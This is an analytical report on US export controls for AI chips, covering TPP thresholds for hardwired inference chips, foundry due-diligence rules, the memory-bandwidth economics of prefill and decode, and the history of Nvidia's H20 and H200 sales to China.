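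The gap could be much wider, because Taalas advertises the speed for one user. Each token has to pass through the model's 32 layers in order, and a user's next token cannot start until the previous one is finished. If every layer has its own circuits, most of the chip is idle while it serves one person. Serving 32 users at once could, in principle, keep every layer in use. The chip's peak would then be up to 32 times the observed rate, and its TPP at 4 bits would be about 35,000, well above the threshold in paragraph .a. Whether this applies to the HC1 depends on how far its layers share circuits and how many users it can serve at once. Neither can be determined from its speed for one user, so classifying the chip requires Taalas's engineering data.

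A larger model also raises the TPP. If Taalas's planned HC2 ran a model with 20 billion weights at the HC1's speed, it would perform 680 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 2,720 at 4 bits or 5,440 at 8 bits. At 8 bits, the chip would fall under paragraph .a whatever its area. Whether BIS controls a chip of that size would therefore depend on the answer to the constants question.

The exclusion for chips outside data centres is unlikely to cover the HC1, because Taalas presents it as part of a 2.5-kilowatt server. It could cover a chip that runs a small model inside a toy or household appliance, as long as the chip's TPP is below 4,800.

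### The presumption for foundries

So far the classification depends on what the designer knows about its own chip, but a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may know much less. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes the case that prompted BIS to act: the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made chips for the Chinese company Sophgo, and they turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerators.

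In its foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or an outside packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in paragraph .a and is for data centres. "Advanced" here means that the foundry used a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, or non-planar transistors. The exporter can overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

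- An approved or authorised designer attests to the chip's TPP and performance density, and the figures put it outside paragraph .a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list attests that the transistor count is below the same limit.

The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text issued in January 2025 gives no higher figure for 2028.

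BIS chose transistor counts because a foundry can check them. Performance is hard to work out from a design file, and a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file. The foundry can instead estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. This may greatly overestimate the count, so for borderline chips BIS also accepts an estimate from standard design software.

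TSMC makes the HC1 on a 6-nanometre process, so the presumption applies. The chip has 53 billion transistors, which exceeds the limit for every year even though it has no HBM. So neither TSMC nor a packaging company can use the transistor count to overcome the presumption.

The transistor count is also a poor measure of how much arithmetic the HC1 can do. In a GPU, more transistors usually mean more processing units, but many of the HC1's transistors store the model. The chip has fewer than seven transistors in total for each of Llama's 8 billion weights. At that ratio, a chip for any model larger than about 4.5 billion weights would exceed 30 billion transistors, however slowly it ran.

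The remaining option is an attestation from Taalas. The company has its headquarters in Toronto, and authorised designers can be based in Canada, Taiwan or other countries in two groups that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regards as low-risk. They must not be located, or have a parent company, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS. Through December 31, 2026, a designer that meets these conditions does not need to apply for authorised status. After that, it must have applied to become an approved designer, and its authorised status lasts only 180 days from the application. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) estimated that postponing the deadline to December 31, 2026 would produce 20 more approved designers.

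AMD and Cerebras were on the first list of approved designers, but Taalas and Etched were not. AMD could therefore attest to hardwired chips it designs without depending on this deadline.

Location or approved status alone doesn't remove the presumption. The designer still has to supply a TPP and a density, which for the HC1 means deciding whether constants count and calculating a true peak. The foundry can rely on those figures, but BIS may later disagree with them.

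Even where the presumption stands, it binds only foundries and packaging companies. AMD or a distributor selling finished HC1 cards would classify them by their actual TPP and density. And a chip in paragraph .a needs a licence only for certain destinations and recipients, so TSMC could probably ship HC1 chips to Toronto without one, but might need one to send them to a Canadian company's plant in Malaysia.

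### What changed in November 2026

The licence requirement behind the presumption became uncertain in May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In guidance from May 2026, BIS explained that it was still enforcing the requirement for chips going to companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, argued in an August letter that foundries still could not tell whether they were allowed to ship unpackaged chips to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

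The November rule removes much of this doubt because BIS kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome. Morrison Foerster explain that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that foundries and packagers can no longer use a transistor count to clear a chip if its designer is in, or has a parent in, one of the country groups of concern, which include China and Russia. The same applies to the five countries, including Singapore, that the rule added to the licence requirements. In these cases, a chip can be cleared only with an attestation from an approved or authorised designer.

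According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into designs below the transistor limit and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count options. The change therefore also worries South Korean industry, which has six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's approved list.

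The rule changes nothing for the HC1, since Taalas is Canadian and the chip was already over the transistor limit. It matters more for small single-model chips. Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs one with 20 billion transistors, enough for a model of about 3 billion weights at the HC1's ratio of transistors to weights. Before November 19, its foundry could package the chip, attest to the transistor count and ship it as an uncontrolled product. Now the foundry must treat it as a paragraph .a data-centre chip unless the start-up gains approved status. The start-up can apply for that status, but a designer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot.

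## Why can a chip with little raw compute be good at inference?

In decode, a chip does so little arithmetic on each byte it reads from memory that memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it runs. Nvidia's H20 has only 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic, which is why it falls outside entry 3A090, but it has 19% more memory bandwidth. It can therefore generate text faster than the H100 for one user or a few dozen. With hundreds of users and short contexts, the H100 is several times as fast.

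### What the chip reads for each token

A large model's weights do not fit in a GPU's SRAM, so the chip has to fetch them from HBM again, layer by layer, each time it generates a token.

The chip also reads the key-value cache, which stores the model's context. In the attention step, the model compares the current token with every earlier token in the conversation. Recomputing the earlier tokens each time would be slow, so the chip keeps two sets of numbers for each one in every layer. The key determines how relevant the earlier token is, and the value holds the information it contributes. The cache grows with every token, and each user has a separate one.

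The chip does very little arithmetic on the weights it reads. Each token takes two operations per weight, which is two operations per byte if the weights have 8 bits and one if they have 16.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline formula

Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity, which *KernelSight-LM* (2026) defines as:

arithmetic intensity = arithmetic operations ÷ bytes moved

The roofline formula uses it to find the highest speed a chip can reach on a task. In *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) it has this form:

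attainable speed = min(peak compute, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The two limits are equal when the intensity matches the chip's peak compute divided by its bandwidth, called the ridge point. With 8-bit numbers, the ridge point is 74 operations per byte for the H20 (296 trillion operations and 4.0 terabytes per second) and 591 for the H100 (1,979 trillion operations and 3.35 terabytes per second). Tasks below the ridge point are memory-bound, so more arithmetic units would not speed them up, while tasks above it are compute-bound and would not benefit from more bandwidth.

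Decode for one user performs two operations per byte, far below the ridge points of both the H20 and the H100. It uses at most 2.7% of the H20's peak arithmetic and 0.34% of the H100's, so nearly all the capacity that TPP measures is idle.

The ridge point has risen because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. It is higher on the H100 than on its predecessor, the A100, so bandwidth limits a larger share of decode work on the H100, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

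### The H20 and the H100 on the same model

Ignoring the key-value cache, a chip running a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights reads 70 gigabytes from memory for each token. At that rate, the H20 can generate at most 57 tokens per second for a single user. The H100 reads memory more slowly and can generate at most 48.

Providers usually group several users' requests into a batch. The chip then reads each weight once and applies it to every user's current token, so a batch of B users has an intensity of 2B operations per byte. According to *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese AI developer StepFun, a chip can use its full compute when 2B ≥ peak compute ÷ bandwidth. The H20 reaches this point at 37 users and the H100 at about 295. Adding users doesn't slow the others down until the batch reaches that size. After that, all the users share a fixed total of about 2,110 tokens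 per second on the H20 and 14,100 on the H100, since each token takes 140 billion operations.

| Users in the batch | H20, total tokens/s | H20, per user | H100, total tokens/s | H100, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 | 48 | 48 |
| 16 | 914 | 57 | 766 | 48 |
| 37 | 2,110 | 57 | 1,770 | 48 |
| 64 | 2,110 | 33 | 3,060 | 48 |
| 295 | 2,110 | 7 | 14,100 | 48 |

The H20 generates more tokens than the H100 when serving up to 44 users. At 295 users, the H100 generates 6.7 times as many tokens as the H20, which is also the ratio of the two chips' peak arithmetic speeds.

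These are ceilings, and real systems fall short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compared the measured speed of models with 7 to 8 billion weights against the same kind of ceiling. It found that decode for one user can be memory-bound without using the chip's full bandwidth.

### Long prompts and long contexts

The H100 has the advantage in prefill. The chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it reads the weights only once. A prompt of 295 tokens therefore has the same arithmetic intensity as a batch of 295 users. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) similarly reports that prefill becomes compute-bound on an H100 at about 256 tokens. On the H20, prefill becomes compute-bound at 37 tokens.

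For the 70-billion-weight model, processing a 4,000-token prompt takes at least 1.9 seconds on the H20 and 0.28 seconds on the H100. The H20 then generates each token of the answer 3.4 milliseconds faster, so it catches up after about 475 tokens. For a single user, the H20 finishes first if the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, therefore suit the H20 better than services that summarise long documents in a paragraph.

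Once decode starts, a long context gives the chip more data to read, because it has to read the cache. Batching does not reduce this work. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can share one read of the weights, but each user's cache is different and the chip must read all of them.

The size of the cache depends on the model's design. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers. Each token of context adds about 164 kilobytes at 8 bits, so a context of 4,096 tokens takes 0.67 gigabytes. Once the weights are loaded, a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for 14 users with contexts of that length, while an H20 with 96 gigabytes has room for 38. To reach a batch of 295, an operator has to spread the model over several chips.

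The next table shows the most tokens per second that each chip can contribute with very large batches, if there is enough memory for all the caches. It assumes that the chip alternates between multiplying by weights, which is compute-bound at that batch size, and reading caches, which is memory-bound.

| Context per user (tokens) | H20, tokens/s | H100, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2,110 | 14,100 |
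| 4,096 | 1,560 | 3,690 |
| 16,384 | 874 | 1,150 |
| 65,536 | 317 | 305 |

At 4,096 tokens, the H100's advantage has fallen from 6.7-fold to 2.4-fold. Above about 50,000 tokens per user, the H20 is faster at every batch size. The usual rule that the H20 is better for small batches and the H100 for large ones is therefore true only for short and medium contexts on a model of this kind.

### How the model's design moves the balance

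Some models reverse the effect of context length because they compress the cache. Each layer of a model runs several attention comparisons in parallel, called heads. In the original form of attention, every head has its own keys and values. Llama and many other models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed record for all the heads. The chip then reads fewer bytes but does much more arithmetic on each byte. With 16-bit numbers, *AMLA* (2025) gives an intensity of 1 for the original form, 8 for a grouped version and about 242 for DeepSeek's. With 8-bit numbers, the same cache takes half the bytes, so the intensity doubles.

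StepFun's paper compares these figures with the chips' ridge points. At 8 bits, attention in the Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba has an intensity of 32, below the H20's 74, so bandwidth sets its speed. DeepSeek-V3's is 512, so the H20 runs out of arithmetic while the H800 does not. The H800 is an older version of the H100 for China, with the same peak arithmetic and slower links between chips. StepFun estimated the cost of generating a million tokens on each chip, assuming rental prices of $2 an hour for the H800 and $0.80 for the H20:

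| Model and context | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8,000 tokens | $0.068 | $0.164 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 32,000 tokens | $0.211 | $0.496 |
| Qwen3 235B, 8,000 tokens | $0.143 | $0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B, 32,000 tokens | $0.535 | $0.206 |

The H20 costs more than twice as much as the H800 for one model and about half as much or less for the other. These theoretical costs assume full use of the hardware, and StepFun was promoting its own model, whose attention has an intensity of 128. But the reversal follows from the chips' specifications and doesn't depend on whether StepFun's model is good.

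Decode stays memory-bound up to larger batch sizes in mixture-of-experts models, which include most large open models. Such a model divides much of each layer into separate blocks of weights called experts and sends each token to only a few of them, so a large batch splits into small ones. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Mixtral 8x22B, which sends each token to two of eight experts. An A100 needs a batch of 156 to use its full arithmetic capacity on an ordinary model with 16-bit weights. With Mixtral, a batch of 156 gives each expert only 39 tokens on average, and the chip uses at most 25% of that capacity in the expert layers.

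DeepSeek-V3 activates a much smaller share of its experts, about 9 in 256. By StepFun's formula, its expert layers become compute-bound at about 1,050 users on H20s and 8,400 on H800s. Operators can reach batches of that size by spreading the experts over many chips, but then the chips have to exchange data at every layer.

Speculative decoding makes extra compute more useful, because the chip does more arithmetic for each read of the weights. A small, fast draft model, or an extra part of the main model, guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass. If most guesses are right, the user gets several tokens in about the time of one. This suits a chip with idle arithmetic units, but wrong guesses waste arithmetic, which becomes a problem when the batch is large.

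Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, measured both effects on H20s in *Together with SGLang*. When they increased the number of draft tokens from two to four while running DeepSeek-R1, throughput rose from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one request per chip, but fell from 675 to 554 with 32 requests per chip.

### What engineers have measured on H20s

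In an early estimate from November 2023, SemiAnalysis put the H20 at over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference (Patel, Nishball and Xie, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*). This is plausible for memory-bound decode because it is close to the 19% difference in bandwidth between the chips. It would not hold for prefill or for large batches with short contexts.

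Ant Group's 2025 measurements show how an H20 performs in a large commercial service. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, with prompts of 4,096 tokens. They used one eight-chip server for prefill and two for decode. The prefill server processed 16,500 prompt tokens per second, and each decode server generated 5,700 output tokens per second.

The output figure comes from the slowest of three service levels. With 48 requests per chip, each chip generated 714 tokens per second, or about 15 for each user. With 12 requests per chip and slightly longer drafts, each generated 423, or about 35 for each user. Four times as many requests produced only 69% more tokens, as expected from the roofline formula for a chip near its compute limit. Zhang and colleagues also rejected a common optimisation because it helped only at batches of 64 or more, where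 the H20 could not meet their speed targets.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each eight-chip H100 server processed 52,300 prompt tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second. That is 3.2 times the H20's rate in prefill and 3.9 times in decode. The comparison is rough because the H100 test used 12 servers, prompts of 2,000 tokens and earlier software. Still, both ratios are well below the 6.7-fold difference in peak arithmetic, even though DeepSeek's compressed attention is poorly suited to the H20.

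In August 2026, Ant Group's engineers published a newer test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights. They ran decode on a later version of the H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory. One server generated up to 271 tokens per second for a single user, according to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026). The best reported figure for Nvidia's B300, a GPU whose design is two years newer, was 383.7 tokens per second. The B300 was 1.42 times as fast, with 1.67 times the bandwidth and about 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed in the number formats the two systems used.

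The B300 figure comes from a separate test, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain. The H20's speed also depended on speculative decoding. In a two-server setup that Ant Group considered more practical, one user got about 38 tokens per second without it and 150 to 174 with it. The faster one-server setup could hold only one request with a million-token context.

The H20's weakness in arithmetic appeared again when the engineers increased the load. In a larger cluster with contexts of 4,000 tokens, each chip generated 75 tokens per second for one request, 418 for eight and 703 for 32, so output grew more slowly than the number of requests. Long prompts were also slow, with 32 H20s in four servers taking 43.7 seconds to process a prompt of a million tokens.

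### Why vendors build separate chips for prefill and decode

A chip that does both prefill and decode leaves most of its HBM bandwidth unused in prefill and most of its arithmetic capacity unused in decode. Both parts are expensive, and HBM is becoming more so. Ma and Patterson (2026) calculate in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that HBM's price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while both fell for standard DRAM over a similar period.

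Operators first separated prefill from decode using ordinary GPUs. One group of servers processes the prompts and sends the key-value caches to another group, which generates the answers. In a planning model, *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) found that this split reduced costs by 35% to 46% but made users wait longer for the first token. The cheapest arrangement used an older A100 for prefill and H100s for decode, even though prefill needs more arithmetic. The H100 has faster memory as well as more compute, and it could serve 2.5 times as many requests as the A100 in decode.

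Moving the 70-billion-weight model's cache for 4,096 tokens across a 25-gigabit link would take about 0.2 seconds. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) modelled a system with A100s for prefill and Groq chips for decode, and found that even over such a link, this system had the lowest total delay for most practical workloads. For the rest, the transfer took more time than the faster decode saved.

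*OpWeave* (2026) proves that, in its cost model, using two kinds of chip saves money only if one is cheaper per operation and the other is cheaper per byte of memory traffic. The H20 and H800 meet this condition at StepFun's prices, where the H20 costs a third as much as the H800 per byte and 2.7 times as much per operation.

Engineers can also split decode itself between two types of chip, one for attention and one for the expert layers. Zhu and colleagues used H20s for attention and L40S GPUs, which have cheap arithmetic but slower memory, for the experts. They measured up to 1.86 times as much decode throughput per unit of cost as the best existing system. But *AFD-Ledger* (2026) re-examined a published pairing of the same two chips and found that the benefit depends on the baseline. In its model, the mixed system generated 96,700 tokens per second against 66,100 for H20s alone, but the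 same budget spent only on L40S GPUs produced 156,300, so high bandwidth does not make the H20 the best choice at every price.

Nvidia has designed chips for both prefill and decode. In September 2025 it announced the Rubin CPX for prefill, with 30 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and, according to Nvidia, 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 instead of HBM. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) called it a game changer in *Another Giant Leap* and argued that getting the full benefit of separating the phases requires specialised hardware. Six months later Nvidia put the CPX aside to concentrate on decode. Nvidia executive Ian Buck explains in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) that operators can speed up prefill by adding more existing GPUs, because the work is easy to divide among them. The CPX would reduce the cost of prefill, but a faster decode chip speeds up every token after the first.

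That decode chip is the Groq 3, which went into full production in August 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026). Each chip has 150 terabytes per second of SRAM bandwidth and performs 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference*. A batch of four users is enough to reach its ridge point of eight operations per byte. Its TPP is 9,600, twice the main export threshold, so a chip built for decode can have a high TPP.

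The Groq 3's weakness is its memory capacity of 500 megabytes, compared with 280 gigabytes on Nvidia's Rubin GPU. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient for large language models, and note that Groq and Cerebras both had to add external DRAM to their systems. For the largest models, Nvidia keeps the expert weights on Groq chips and leaves attention and the caches to Rubin GPUs. Buck says two racks of Groq chips and one of GPUs can then do work that would otherwise take dozens of Groq racks.

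For smaller models, the Groq chips can handle all of decode. NVIDIA reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second for one user on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, with a context of 100,000 tokens. At 8 bits per weight, the rack's 256 chips together have enough bandwidth to read that model more than a million times per second, so memory bandwidth is no longer the main limit. In explaining the design, NVIDIA focuses on the delay when the chips exchange results.

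Later decode chips may be designed with less arithmetic throughput. Ma and Patterson propose stacking memory and logic vertically to increase bandwidth, but a stack is difficult to cool. One of their solutions is to reduce heat by running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage, which is acceptable because decode needs little arithmetic. Such a chip could have a lower TPP than the H20 and considerably more bandwidth.

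## What happened with Nvidia's H20, and what did it show?

Nvidia designed the H20 to maximise memory bandwidth while staying under the October 2023 limits on arithmetic performance, and sold it in China without a licence for more than a year. In April 2025 the US government stopped the sales without changing the definition in entry 3A090. It reversed the decision three months later, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia earned only about $60 million from it under the new licences. By late 2026 Nvidia was shipping neither the H20 nor the more powerful H200 to China.

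### A chip built to the 2023 rule

Before the H20, Nvidia sold the H800 in China under the October 2022 controls. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips. Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, according to IFP.

Nvidia introduced the H20 in early 2024 in response to the October 2023 rule. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said in an August 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, that Nvidia had "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled". The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 because it has six stacks of HBM instead of five.

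Chinese companies bought the H20 throughout 2024. IFP estimated in April 2025 that about a million H20s were already in China. It counted pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for another 1.3 million, worth more than $16 billion, or about $12,300 per chip. According to Heim, many Biden administration officials wanted to act against the H20, but they disagreed about how and ran out of time.

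### The licence requirement of April 2025

In April 2025, the Trump administration sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. IFP had recommended such a letter shortly before Nvidia disclosed receiving one.

The legal basis was a separate rule about how buyers use chips. It forbids exporters to send certain chips, including some below the 3A090 thresholds, to China for use in a "supercomputer", which BIS defines by the performance of the whole machine. IFP calculated that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s would reach the limit. To stay below it, the three buyers would have had to divide their orders among about 500 data centres, which IFP considered very unlikely because AI data centres benefit so much from size. IFP also argued that Tencent had probably exceeded the limit already when it trained its Hunyuan-Large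 model. It inferred this by estimating how long the training would have taken on a smaller cluster and judging that to be too slow.

The letter took much less time to issue than a new regulation would have. But it applied only to the company that received it and did not change the thresholds in 3A090. Another company could still have designed a chip with the same specifications and classified it as uncontrolled.

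Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). In the following quarter, which ended on July 27, 2025, it sold no H20s to customers in China. A customer outside China bought about $650 million worth, and Nvidia reversed $180 million of its earlier write-down (Nvidia, 2025).

Nvidia's total revenue from customers headquartered in China also fell, from $9.7 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $4.0 billion in the next, according to comparative figures in its report for July 2026. These totals cover all of Nvidia's products, including some that went to sites outside China, so they only roughly indicate how large the H20 business was.

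### Licences without customers

The government changed its mind in July 2025 and began reviewing licence applications late that month. By the end of August it had approved some Chinese customers, but Nvidia had not yet shipped them any chips, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

In August, President Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue from the licensed sales and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated him down to 15%. He called the H20 "obsolete" and said Huawei already made a similar chip.

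Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast for the next quarter, but its finance chief, Colette Kress, said they could reach $5 billion if political obstacles eased, Fortune (2025) reported. Actual sales were about $50 million, according to a summary of the company's next results call, *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Another summary, Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China.

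Beijing had by then warned Chinese companies against using the H20. When Nvidia published its annual report in early 2026, its licensed sales of the chip had reached only about $60 million. At $12,300 each, that is fewer than 5,000 chips, compared with the 1.3 million on order in April 2025. The US government's 15% share would have come to about $9 million.

Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 6000D did no better than the H20. It uses graphics memory instead of HBM and was meant for customers who could no longer get the H20, but Beijing banned it outright, according to the policy analyst Anton Leicht in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. The older L20 and L2 have much less memory bandwidth than the H20, so they were poor substitutes for it in decode.

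### The H200 and the position in late 2026

In December 2025, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 outperforms the original H20 in both arithmetic and memory bandwidth. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for it case by case. The US government later approved ten buyers, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the US on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China.

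Nvidia received a licence in February to sell small quantities, but ByteDance and Tencent did not take their first deliveries until August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that even then, most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough power to run them.

In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips in China. That was 40 times its licensed H20 revenue up to early 2026, but only about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter.

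On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China, a category that includes both the H20 and the H200. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Earlier that month, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

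Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast is weak evidence by itself, because Nvidia made the same assumption in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is much stronger evidence.

Nvidia's latest full quarterly report covers the period to July 26, 2026, because the company missed the deadline for the next one, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). The July report gives revenue of $7.9 billion from customers headquartered in China, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. This increase doesn't show that H20 sales had recovered, because Nvidia counts the revenue by where the buyer is headquartered, regardless of where it ships the products.

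### The case for stopping the sales

IFP and Heim both argued that the H20 was too useful to sell, because reasoning models had made fast text generation more important. IFP said the chip was 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference, but this is true only for memory-bound decode.

Heim thought the number of chips mattered even more than their quality. US officials had estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. If Nvidia sold China a million H20s, as some people projected, that would be five times as many. Heim said selling only a few thousand would be very different.

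Supporters of a ban also doubted that Huawei could fill the gap. IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance. Huawei had obtained more than two million dies from TSMC through shell companies and had stockpiled HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. IFP estimated that this was enough for about a million 910Cs, after which Huawei would have to depend on less advanced Chinese production. Heim noted that the 910C had a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 4.0 for the H20, and that Huawei could no longer legally buy more of the memory it used.

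IFP also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 for China used manufacturing capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American customer. Leicht describes, but does not adopt, another argument for a ban, which is that even if Chinese companies used H20s only for inference, doing so would free their smuggled GPUs for training.

### The case for selling

Huang had long argued that export controls would encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips and shut American suppliers out of the market, as Fortune noted. Supporters of sales also wanted Chinese programmers to keep using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, because developers who have built systems on it find it hard to switch. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, talked about getting China addicted to American technology.

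The technology writer Ben Thompson made a different argument, that China would be less likely to invade Taiwan if it depended on chips made there. Heim accepted this only "on the margin", and ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider thought many other considerations would matter more to a Chinese leader deciding whether to go to war.

Leicht made a more detailed strategic case, though he did not commit to its conclusion. His premise was that US policy had aimed to stop China from developing frontier models without holding back its wider economy. He saw the H20 as a chip more for deploying models than for developing them, though he accepted that inference also helps to improve models. China planned to use AI throughout its economy, he argued, so a ban on inference chips would look like an attack on its growth. Beijing might then respond with sabotage, export restrictions of its own or a state-run AI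 project. A US government that believed it was winning would have good reason not to provoke such a response.

He also thought sales would give the United States a temporary technical advantage, because Chinese companies running their models on Nvidia chips would put less work into optimizing their software for Huawei's. He did not expect exports to have much effect on how fast China expanded chip production, which he considered a government priority in any case. Huang disagreed, arguing that the controls themselves would speed up Chinese alternatives.

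The reasons BIS gave for the original 2022 controls already included uses of trained models, so a ban on the H20 would have put more emphasis on deployment without introducing a new concern. Leicht's account of US policy is therefore only partly right. He quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, who said in 2024 that the United States was not trying to hold China back.

Leicht's most serious concern was that each H20 a Chinese company used at home could free a Huawei chip for sale abroad, where it would compete with American products. This would weaken the Trump administration's policy of spreading US technology, which it was using to justify the H20 sales.

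### How the predictions turned out

Supporters of a ban were right that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips more than domestic ones. Reuters reported in November 2026 that demand from technology companies was still strong while Beijing held back import approvals. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months.

Some forecasters wrongly predicted how many H20s would reach China because they expected US policy to be the main constraint. The US allowed sales again in July 2025, but the Chinese government discouraged them. US licences therefore had little effect on how much computing power China gained from the H20.

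IFP's argument about manufacturing capacity was too optimistic in the short run. Nvidia could not turn finished H20s into H100s, which is partly why it took such a large charge. The argument is more convincing over a longer period, because Nvidia found other buyers for its production. In the quarter after the ban, its data-centre revenue rose 5% to $41.1 billion, even though it sold no H20s in China. A year later, quarterly data-centre revenue reached $89.0 billion. Nvidia was still reporting supply constraints in July 2026.

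Huang correctly predicted that Nvidia would lose much of the Chinese market, but it is less clear that he was right about the cause. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington reopened sales, and it restricted the H200, a much better chip, after Washington offered it. If US restrictions had been the only reason, relaxing them should have brought more orders. The sales figures fit two explanations. Years of changing rules may have convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, and Leicht links Beijing's warnings about the H20 to Washington's repeated reversals. Heim believed that China had already decided to build its own industry, and that Chinese companies were buying Huawei chips in case US policy changed again.

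The evidence that the ban helped Huawei is also mixed. Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR has a much higher TPP than the H20, but it is mainly a prefill chip and does not replace the H20 in decode. Huawei's progress could also have many causes, and there is no comparable period without controls to measure it against.

Leicht suggested that a strong American commitment to selling inference chips might repair the damage. The United States went further by licensing the H200, but Beijing still restricted imports. His warning about drastic Chinese retaliation is harder to judge, because the ban lasted only about three months. His concern about Huawei's exports is untested, because so few H20s entered China under the licences.

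Some analysts had proposed that Chinese companies rent H20s in data centres outside China. Leicht doubted that Beijing would accept this, because the United States could cut off access at any time. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres supports his view.

### What the episode proves about thresholds

Nvidia kept the H20's total processing performance (TPP) just under the limit and gave the chip more memory bandwidth than the H100. This is clear evidence that a chip designer will respond to a limit on one kind of performance by improving another that is unrestricted.

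In August 2025, Heim mentioned rumours of an H20 with a newer kind of HBM, which would raise its bandwidth to about five terabytes per second without increasing its arithmetic speed. The 141-gigabyte version that Ant Group tested in 2026 fits that description, with a bandwidth of about 4.8 terabytes per second. Nvidia had therefore increased the H20's bandwidth by a fifth without changing its TPP.

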